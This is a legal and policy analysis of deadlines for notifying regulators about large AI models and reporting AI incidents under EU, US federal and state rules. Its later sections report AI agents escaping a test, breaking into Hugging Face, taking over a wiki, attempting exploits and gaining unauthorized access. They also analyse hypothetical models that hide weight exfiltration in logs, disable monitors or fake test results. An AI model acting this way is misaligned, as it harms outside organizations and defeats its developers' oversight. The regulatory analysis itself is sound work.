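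*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a press briefing on 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents. A spokesman said the Commission could restrict or even recall models, but the Commission also would not tell journalists which model versions were available in the EU.

Outsiders therefore can't check whether the early-notice rule works, because they can't tell a notice that arrived 46 days before training from one that arrived after release. Publishing just the date of each notice would help a lot, since anyone could compare it with the model's release date.

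### The review of the threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the whole AI Act. Under Article 51, it "shall" do so when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art.

The review has been slow. The Commission's research service, the JRC (2025), set up a pool of experts in September 2024, and one of their six reports dealt with compute thresholds. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) of the regulatory news service MLex reported that the Commission would brief member states on plans for an update that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

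The following April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to one, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The Commission's undated web page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". The text in force after the July 2026 amendments still sets the threshold at 10^25.

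The argument for raising the threshold is that the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which keep improving. *Training Compute Thresholds* estimated in 2024 that training compute was growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, one of the world's largest training runs would use only about a sixteenth as much compute as the largest run two years later. If the threshold stays fixed, the class gradually fills with models that no longer fit the definition, and the Commission has to spend time on their providers' notices and arguments.

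But if a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations can help someone make a weapon, it can still do so after rivals' bigger models have pushed it out of the leading group. Training methods are also improving, which is another reason to keep the threshold where it is or even lower it. The Act's relative definition favors raising the threshold, while its purpose of controlling serious risks gives weight to keeping or lowering it.

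Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would make little difference for the largest models. A company planning a run of 10^27 operations knows well before training that it will pass either threshold, so its notice would be due on the same day. But developers of models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would no longer have to notify the Commission within two weeks. These models are also too small for the state laws to cover, so the Commission would have to discover any dangerous ones by other means.

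## What the 2023 US executive order required and what became of it

The US government tried to get early notice of large models before the EU did, starting with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The government planned to have companies report regularly on what they were training and what they intended to train next, instead of setting a deadline for each model that crossed a threshold. The Commerce Department ran one mandatory survey and proposed a permanent reporting rule, but President Trump revoked the order before the rule became final.

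### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from companies. Companies had to supply information "on an ongoing basis", and the order left the department to decide how often.

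The duty covered companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to do so. They had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how they protected those weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behavior.

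The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run of whether a model could help people obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself. This came close to a federal duty to report dangerous capabilities, but the order set no deadline for reporting a finding, and companies that had run no tests had no results to report.

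The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. It told the department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking. Through those reports, the government would have learned of some training runs without relying on the developer.

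### The thresholds for models and clusters

The order defined a dual-use foundation model mainly by what it could do. The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards against misuse.

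The order also set thresholds to apply until the department chose its own. The main one was 10^26 operations, but for models trained mostly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it was 10^23. The state laws later adopted only the 10^26 threshold.

A cluster had to be reported if its machines were in a single data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. That is about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the peak speed used earlier, 989 trillion operations per second each. At 40% utilization, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A cluster of 90,000 chips would need only three or four days more but would not have had to be reported, so the government would have had to learn of that run from the developer's own report.

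### The Defense Production Act as a legal basis

An executive order directs the government and can't by itself oblige private companies to file reports, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether US industry can support national defense. An earlier order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that also runs export controls.

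In the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), the bureau reasoned that the government needed to know which companies were building the most capable AI models, and whether those models were reliable and secure, because makers of military vehicles, surveillance equipment and security software already used AI. The bureau said the government also needed to know what an enemy could do with the models, in case the defense industry required investment to counter the threat.

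This argument is stronger for a survey than for permanent supervision. The act expressly covers industry studies, and asking who is building large models is clearly part of one. Quarterly questions about the safety of a commercial chatbot are further from that purpose, and an opponent could have argued that Congress never approved them. The bureau could have answered that the act also lets the president "require such reports" as are needed to administer it, and that its definition of national defense includes homeland security. After the order was revoked, the dispute had little practical importance.

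### The survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before the department's deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Boak (2024) reported the new requirement three days later in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.

The public knows little about what companies reported. The proposed rule confirms that the bureau collected the kinds of information the order called for, but it doesn't give the number of respondents or describe their answers. It estimates that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters in September 2024. It also says the compute threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", so in its first year the duty mostly concerned models that companies had yet to build.

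### The proposed quarterly cycle

On 11 September 2024, the bureau proposed repeating the survey every quarter, because a single survey soon goes out of date. A company would have to notify the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations, and of any large cluster, that it had under way or planned within the next six months.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Notice of current and planned activity | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
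| Answers to the bureau's questions | 30 calendar days from receiving them |
| Corrected version of an incomplete filing | 14 calendar days from the bureau's request |
| Answers to follow-up questions | 7 calendar days, or longer if the bureau agrees |
| Confirmation that there is nothing to report | Every quarter, for seven quarters after the one covered by a notice |

The first notice would only identify the activity. Details on security, model weights and test results would come in reply to the bureau's questions, and the bureau set itself no deadline for sending them. If a company gave notice on 15 April of a training run starting on 1 August, and the bureau took a week over each of its steps, it would send questions on 22 April and receive answers by 22 May. If the answers were incomplete, it would say so on 29 May and receive a corrected version by 12 June. It would send follow-up questions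 on 19 June and receive replies by 26 June, five weeks before training began.

A company that planned well ahead would always have given three to six months' notice, because each quarterly filing covered the next six months. But a company that decided quickly could have finished a run before notice was due. If it decided on 16 April to start a 58-day run on 1 May, it would finish on 28 June, and its notice would not be due until 15 July. The cluster reports would have helped, since the bureau would probably have known already that the company had enough chips for such a run.

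The proposal also raised the network speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center. It defined training to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and left biological models to a separate survey.

The draft was less clear about dangerous capabilities that a company discovered after training. According to the bureau's explanation, companies would report any "additions, updates, or changes" to what they had already filed. But the text of the rule required a notice only for training runs and clusters. A company that had finished training and planned no new run might have confirmed that it had nothing to report, even if its latest tests showed dangerous capabilities.

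### Burden, confidentiality and the choice of threshold

The bureau estimated that the companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two working weeks for one person every quarter. Even if only five companies had to file, the reports would have cost very little compared with a training run above 10^26 operations.

Keeping the companies' information confidential was a harder problem. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, although its draft had companies send their quarterly notices by email. The Defense Production Act prohibits publication unless the president determines that withholding the information would be contrary to the national defense. This protects companies from disclosure to their competitors but doesn't stop a foreign intelligence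 service from stealing a file on how each company guards its weights. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the same concern about a later, voluntary scheme.

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, criticized the use of computing thresholds in its response to the bureau, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024). The objection was somewhat stronger here because the order defined the models it targeted by their dangerous abilities.

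### The revocation and the unfinished rule

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. An order published on 31 January (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review every action that agencies had taken under the revoked order, including the survey and the proposed rule. Trump later described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that also targets state AI laws.

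The proposed rule never took effect. AGORA, an online tracker of AI laws and policies, lists it as not "enacted or otherwise finalized" in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy from November 2024. It is unclear whether the bureau formally withdrew the rule, but this makes little practical difference because a proposed rule is not binding. Revoking the executive order did not repeal the Defense Production Act, so a future president could order another survey as long as Congress keeps the Act's powers in force.

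### Federal duties in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal law appears to require AI developers in general to report a new model, a dangerous capability or an AI incident by a fixed deadline. The government has relied on voluntary arrangements and occasional orders to individual companies.

In May 2026 Trump abruptly canceled the signing of a draft order that would have given the government 90 days with new models before release. The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, cut this to 30 days, as Tom's Hardware reported. Agencies use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for "up to 30 days" before they plan to release such a model to other trusted partners, according to the text quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Because the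 30 days is a maximum, it does not guarantee the government a minimum period of warning.

Officials finished the detailed framework in August but kept it private. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

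Some critics argue that the scheme is voluntary only in name. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement also covered sharing them with foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled access to both models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the order to Anthropic as an implicit threat behind OpenAI's decision.

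That seems a fair reading of the pressure on companies, but the pressure doesn't amount to a duty to notify regulators. The Anthropic order was binding, but it applied to one company and to models already available. OpenAI complied with a request. Executive Order 14409 states that it does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A company that knows it may face an export order has a reason to talk to officials early, but no deadline for doing so.

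On 29 September the White House announced a further order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, which suggests cooperation rather than a legal deadline. Voluntary promises can still have legal consequences. In November, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to think carefully before making such promises and to check that they match what the companies tell Congress and regulators.

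Congress could create a binding duty. One of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer would require incident reports and outside audits, but none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a federal requirement that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

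### Calendar dates compared with deadlines that follow an event

A hypothetical company reserves chips on 10 January for a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. The run lasts from 1 August to 28 September. The company uses the model internally over the winter and releases it on 1 April. No critical safety incident occurs.

| Arrangement | What sets the date | First notice or access |
|---|---|---|
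| EU AI Act | The company knows that the model will pass the threshold | By 24 January, six months before training |
| Proposed US rule of 2024 | The calendar, for activity in the next six months | 15 April, 108 days before training |
| US voluntary review of 2026 | Planned release | Access from 2 March at the earliest, five months after training |
| State incident deadlines | A critical safety incident | None |

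(The states' periodic summaries of internal risk might mention the model before release, and a company in the voluntary scheme might approach the government earlier to ask whether its model is covered.)

The proposed rule does less well at alerting the government quickly to a dangerous capability. Suppose the company discovers on 16 December that the model can carry out serious cyberattacks. If it had another training run to report, it would file its next notice on 15 January. Its answers to any questions the government sent that day would be due on 14 February, 60 days after the discovery. The 15-day trigger that California dropped would have required a report by 31 December.

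A fixed reporting schedule lets a regulator see when a report is missing, which a faster incident deadline can't do. When a company files no incident report, the authority can't tell whether nothing happened, staff missed an incident, or the company kept quiet about one. Under the proposed rule, a company that had filed once would have had to file again the next quarter even if it had nothing to report, so the bureau would have known the day after the due date that a filing was missing.

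## Reporting serious incidents to the EU AI Office

In addition to the two-week notice about a model's size, the AI Act requires a report when a model contributes to serious harm. Article 55, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and to report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

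The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns that phrase into deadlines in days for the companies that sign the code.

### What counts as a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
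- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has complained about this. The Commission has drafted guidance on reporting incidents, but it covers a different duty, for providers of "high-risk" AI systems such as hiring software. Latham & Watkins points out that the draft doesn't address Article 55.

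The definition also refers to an AI *system*, meaning a product built around a model, while Article 55 applies to the company that provides the model. A company might argue that a model still in testing isn't yet part of any system. Recital 115 suggests otherwise, because it says the provider should report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. A recital helps courts interpret the Act but can't create a duty by itself.

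The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which aren't on the Act's list. These include cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration", in which an intruder or the model itself moves the weights out of secure storage. But under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail wherever the two conflict. If thieves copy a model's weights but haven't yet used them, the company could therefore argue that no serious incident, as the Act defines it, has happened. The AI Office could answer that stealing a model worth billions is serious harm to property, or that the company promised to report such thefts, so a signatory would be unwise to rely on this argument.

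### Two, five, ten or fifteen days

A signatory has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for the other harms. These appear to be calendar days, since the Code specifies "business days" for other filings. A company that finds on a Friday that its model was involved in the destruction of a power station would have to report by Sunday. The deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the glossary doesn't define.

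A company gets twice as long to report a death as a security breach, probably because an attacker or a stolen model can do more damage within days, which makes a quick warning more useful. It can also take time to work out whether a chatbot's advice contributed to someone's death.

All four periods start when the Signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". If a company reads about an attack on a hospital and has no reason to connect it with its own model, the periods haven't started.

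The duty to report also arises if signatories "establish or suspect with reasonable likelihood such a causal relationship" between the model and the harm, even if the model contributed only indirectly.

It is unclear whether a company that reasonably suspects its model's involvement in an incident counts as aware of it, which would start the two-day deadline. Suppose an attack permanently disables part of a power grid on 3 May. On 6 May the AI company finds logs suggesting that the attackers probably wrote their code with its model, and on 20 May an investigation confirms it. The report is due on 8 May if reasonable suspicion counts as awareness, and on 22 May if only confirmation does. The first reading is better, because under the second a company could suspect its model's involvement for weeks without any deadline running.

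Signatories must look for incidents in sources such as police reports, news stories, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, so a company can't safely avoid awareness by not looking. The Code sets no minimum frequency for these reviews. Signatories must also tell users, and companies that build on the model, how to report incidents.

Read literally, the wording allows the deadline for reporting a death to pass before the victim dies. If a company learns on 1 March that its model contributed to a serious injury, it has until 16 March to report. If the victim then dies on 13 March, the ten-day limit for a death also ran from 1 March, so it expired on 11 March. The AI Office would presumably not enforce that earlier deadline, but a company can avoid the problem by reporting serious injuries within ten days.

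### From the first report to the last

The Code splits reporting into three stages. In the example below, a company learns on 1 March that criminals used its model in a serious cyberattack and resolves the incident on 10 June.

| Filing | Deadline | Required content | Latest date in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial report | 5 days after awareness, for this kind of incident | Start and end dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model involved, material showing its involvement, the company's response, any recommendations to the authorities | 6 March |
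| Intermediate reports | At least every 4 weeks while the incident is unresolved | Updates to the initial report, and further details as available | 3 April, 1 May and 29 May |
| Final report | 60 days after resolution | All of the above, a root cause analysis, and related patterns from monitoring | 9 August |

If the company doesn't yet have some of the information, it must say so in the report. An incomplete first report is therefore acceptable, which makes a late one harder to excuse. The company may cover several similar incidents in one report if they happen within the reporting period, but the deadline for the first incident still applies.

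The root cause analysis has to describe the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. In the example, the complete version could arrive 161 days after the company first knew. The AI Office should see parts of it sooner, because intermediate reports must include whatever is available.

The company also has considerable control over when the last 60 days begin. Samwald and colleagues define an incident as resolved once the signatory has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The signatory has no deadline for adopting these measures, although the four-weekly reports continue until it does.

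GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* criticizes the EU rules for not requiring an independent investigation. The company writes the root cause analysis of its own failure. Signatories must keep their incident records for at least five years, and the AI Office can ask for more documents, but officials have to know what to ask for.

The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. To make filing less frightening, the Code states that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to EU data-protection law, under which reporting a data breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but the firm doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

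### The legal weight of a Code deadline

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Neither Meta nor China's DeepSeek is on the list. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that other parts of the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation".

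Many of the 21 are small firms that the incident deadlines probably don't affect. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting say they assumed that only about five to 15 providers would have systemic-risk models.

Under Article 55, providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers, but the Act gives no such presumption to a provider that follows the Code. The Commission and the member states have endorsed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, but its opening text states that following it is not "conclusive evidence".

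A company such as Meta, which follows neither the code of practice nor a harmonised standard, needs "alternative adequate means of compliance" under the AI Act, as quoted by METR. This could mean writing its own incident procedure, with its own time limits, and persuading the Commission that those limits avoid undue delay.

Missing a Code deadline is therefore not automatically a breach of the Act. The Commission would still have to show undue delay, and the strength of its case would depend on whether the company had signed the Code. Suppose a signatory and a non-signatory each report a cyberattack eight days after learning that their model was involved. The signatory is in a weak position because it accepted the Code's five-day limit as workable and chose the Code as its way of proving compliance. It would need a good explanation for the extra three days. The non-signatory never accepted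 that limit and could defend eight days on the facts, though the Commission would surely ask why its competitors can report in five. Either company would struggle to defend a report made after 30 days.

Meeting the deadline isn't a complete defense. If a signatory had all the facts about a serious injury on the first day and waited until the fifteenth, the Commission could argue that the delay was undue, though its endorsement of the 15-day limit would make that case awkward to bring. No EU court appears to have ruled on any of this.

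When the Commission confirmed the Code, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

### Deadlines for frameworks and model reports

Signatories must also give the AI Office documents even when no serious incident has occurred. The first is a safety and security framework, which sets out how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks. The company must approve it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of approval.

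In the earlier example, the company notified the Commission on 24 January of a training run starting on 1 August. It would have to approve its framework by 21 February, and the AI Office would have the framework about a week later, five months before training began.

Signatories must define tiers of systemic risk, which work much like capability thresholds. In their frameworks, they must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached so far. This estimate is potentially the earliest warning of dangerous capabilities that any of the four laws provides. However, it can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, so a company can keep it vague, and no fixed deadline applies when a model actually exceeds that tier. Companies must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months after release, and sooner if a model's capabilities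 have changed enough to make the framework inadequate.

The second document is the model report, due by release. It must justify why the risks are acceptable, give the relevant test results with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. If the company uses the 15-business-day extension, its interim report must include the justification but not the full test results. The AI Office might not see the full results until three weeks after release.

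A company that decides an event wasn't serious enough to report doesn't have to tell the AI Office about that decision unless officials ask. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly that nobody compels providers to disclose judgments such as when to stop testing. This is slightly overstated for signatories, whose model reports must explain how they decided to proceed.

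Under the Code, a company may have to revise its framework or model report after a near miss, a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The company has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish a revised model report, and then five business days to send it to the AI Office. The AI Office might therefore not hear about a near miss in March until May or June, even if the company met every fixed deadline.

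### Reports filed since August 2025

Only one serious-incident report appears to be publicly known. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July 2026 breach in which its models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report in this case but might not require one in future cases.

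Two articles disagree about which incident OpenAI reported to the AI Office. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) said that a Commission spokesman had confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report, and linked the report to a German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over as a discussion forum. Ten days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach and not of the wiki. Hennis seems to have linked a real filing to the wrong incident. The Commission didn't say when it received the report, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI met the five-day limit.

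A Commission spokesperson also confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers had disclosed that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May, including by trying to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that the company couldn't confirm the attempted exploits.

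Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, which is plausible, but neither failure to report clearly broke the rules. Hennis notes that the wiki takeover caused no deaths and did not shut down critical infrastructure. If the agents tried and failed to exploit a flaw in RubyGems, that would probably be a near miss, which has no reporting deadline. If they succeeded, OpenAI would have had a much weaker reason not to report it.

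It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic filed a formal report after one of its models gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations over the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews story, says the AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The original story, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

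## Reporting critical safety incidents in California, New York and Illinois

The state laws require a report only after a critical safety incident, a much narrower category than the EU's serious incident. Suppose criminals direct a frontier model, step by step, in a ransomware attack on a hospital, and a patient dies. A company that signed the EU's Code must report the death within ten days of learning that its model was involved. In California, New York and Illinois, it would probably not have to report the death, because nobody gained access to the model's weights, the model followed its users' instructions, and one death is far below the states' threshold for a catastrophe.

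### The four kinds of incident

The California Legislature enacted the definition in September 2025, and New York and Illinois adopted its four parts word for word.

| Kind of incident | Harm required | Not enough on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (removal) | Death or bodily injury | Theft of the weights, or misuse of the model through a customer account |
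| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Some harm; the size is open to argument | A near miss that hurts nobody and damages nothing |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Damage to property |
| Deception of the developer | None | Deception of a customer or another outsider |

Incidents involving model weights or loss of control are reportable if they cause any bodily injury, however minor. If a company loses control of a model that runs warehouse machinery and one worker breaks a wrist, the company must report it. If the machinery destroys $900 million of stock but hurts nobody, the company doesn't have to report it unless the model also deceived the company.

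The catastrophic-risk category is harder to interpret. Suppose a model helps someone release a pathogen that could have killed thousands, far above the definition's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, but it kills three people. The developer could argue that the catastrophic risk never materialized. The state could answer that the text requires only "harm resulting from" such a risk and sets no minimum for that harm. The developer's reading fits the word "materialization" better, but it would leave the authorities without a report of a largely failed biological attack, which is strange for a law meant to warn them.

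The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and a model's help with a weapon if similar information is publicly accessible from a source other than an AI model. Cyberattacks and crimes count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, but expert help with a biological or nuclear weapon counts even when a person directs every step. In New York and Illinois, at least, a fall in share prices doesn't count toward the $1 billion damage threshold.

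All four kinds of incident must involve a frontier model. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with smaller models but don't require it, and New York's reporting section doesn't mention smaller models. A distilled copy trained with 3 × 10^24 operations could therefore injure someone without the developer having to report it, even if the copy kept most of the original model's ability.

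### When a model deceives its developer

Deception is the only kind of critical safety incident that can alert the authorities before anyone is harmed, so the wording of its definition matters most. An event must meet all four elements of that definition.

**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** None of the laws defines "deceptive techniques". The phrase suggests a method rather than a mistake, so a model that misreads a test result and wrongly reports success probably hasn't used one. A model that breaks through a security barrier but leaves a complete record of the break-in may not have either. The deception must also be aimed at the model's developer, so lying to a customer doesn't qualify.

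The purpose of the deception must be to subvert controls or monitoring, but it doesn't have to succeed. A forged log entry that staff spot within a minute could still qualify. Cheating on an assigned task is less clear. A model that fakes its test results to earn a better score has deceived its developer, but whether it has subverted a control depends on what the developer used the test for.

Developers don't have to report a model's deception if it occurs during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Safety researchers often build situations that tempt a model to deceive, and without this exception every successful experiment might need a report. But the exception covers only such evaluations, so it doesn't obviously apply if a model deceives its monitors during a test of its programming skill or during ordinary training.

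**In a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.** The laws give no baseline for the increase and no figure for "materially". Suppose an incident leads a company to raise its estimate of the yearly chance that its model contributes to a catastrophe from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The new estimate is ten times higher, but the company might still call the increase immaterial. The first time a model disables a monitor and conceals having done so, staff raise their estimate of the risk. By the tenth time they may learn nothing new, and the company could argue that the incident demonstrates no *increase*. A developer that already considered its model dangerous would then have less to report than one that considered its model safe.

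The table applies these elements to some hypothetical events.

| Event | Reportable? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent edits its activity log to hide that it has copied its weights to an outside server | Very probably | It meets all four elements |
| A model tells a customer that it has deleted files when it hasn't | No | It deceived the customer, not the developer |
| A model leaves its test environment through an open network connection and records every step | Probably not | It deceived nobody |
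| A model hides an attempt to switch off monitoring, in a test built to see whether it would | No | The test was designed to elicit the behavior |
| A model fakes the results of a coding exercise during training | Doubtful | The effect on catastrophic risk may be slight |

The laws don't say clearly whether a model still in training counts as a frontier model, but the more sensible reading is that it does. They define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. By day 20 of training, the 50,000-chip cluster described at the start has performed only about 3.5 × 10^25, so if the model deceives its developer that day, a lawyer could argue that it isn't yet a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer to include someone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which treats the unfinished model as one already. A regulator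 would also want to know early about a model that deceives its developer during training.

### California's 15 days

California requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report a critical safety incident involving one of its frontier models to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The duty is in section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces in full.

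Unlike the EU, California has no separate rule against undue delay. A company that has every fact on the first day can lawfully wait until the fifteenth, unless someone's life is in danger.

### The 72-hour rules in New York and Illinois

Section 1422 of New York's General Business Law requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of a determination that one has occurred, or within 72 hours of learning facts that establish a reasonable belief that one has (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). The text joins these starting points with "or" and doesn't specify which applies when they fall on different days.

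Illinois avoids that problem by having only one starting point. Under the text enacted by the General Assembly, the 72 hours run from the developer "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that there has been an incident, so a company can't postpone the deadline by delaying its formal conclusion.

In Illinois, a developer must send its report to both the emergency agency and the Attorney General. In New York, the developer files with one office, which must then consider passing the report to the Attorney General.

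### Disclosure within 24 hours

All three states require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The 24-hour rule applies only once there is a critical safety incident, and most kinds require harm first, so it may not cover an attack that is about to happen. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights on Monday and on Tuesday threaten to use them against a water plant on Thursday. The theft isn't yet a critical safety incident because nobody has been hurt, so the rule doesn't apply. (Any sensible company would call the police anyway, and other laws may require it to.) The rule works better when a developer has lost control of a model that has already injured someone and endangers others, or when a model has deceived its developer and still controls something dangerous.

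The 24-hour disclosure may also leave the AI regulator uninformed. A California developer could phone the police on the first day and file nothing with the Office of Emergency Services until day 15. It might argue that the call was enough, because California and New York make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the emergency rule. That argument is weak, since the police have no duty to forward the information and the law specifies what the ordinary report must contain. Illinois puts both duties in one subsection without the words "subject to", so a developer there must clearly do both.

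### What a report contains

The states ask for very little. Each must set up a reporting form with four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

Illinois separately lists what the developer's disclosure "shall include", and that list has only the first three items. A developer could therefore claim that it may leave the question about internal use blank, although the form must include it.

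Unlike the EU's rules, these lists don't require the developer to explain the cause, count the victims or describe its response. They also don't require it to state when it learned of the incident, which is a more serious omission because the deadlines run from that moment. Suppose California's office receives a report on 20 April of an incident dated 1 March. The report is 34 days late if the company discovered the incident on 2 March, but five days early if it discovered it on 10 April. The office can't tell which from the required contents, though it could add a question to the form without a change in the law.

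A developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report. It can therefore safely file early with incomplete information, but the follow-up is optional, whereas the EU's Code requires updates and a final report. A developer could file three sentences and send nothing more about the incident. It still couldn't make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it did so in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so a developer that discovers a serious error in its first report would be wise to correct it.

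Members of the public can report incidents through the same channels. The agencies must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so a researcher who reports an incident the developer missed cannot be sure that anyone will read the report.

### Confidentiality and sharing

Incident reports are exempt from each state's public records law, so journalists and competitors can't obtain them by request. The confidential summaries of risk from internal use are also exempt, and stricter rules limit which officials may see them.

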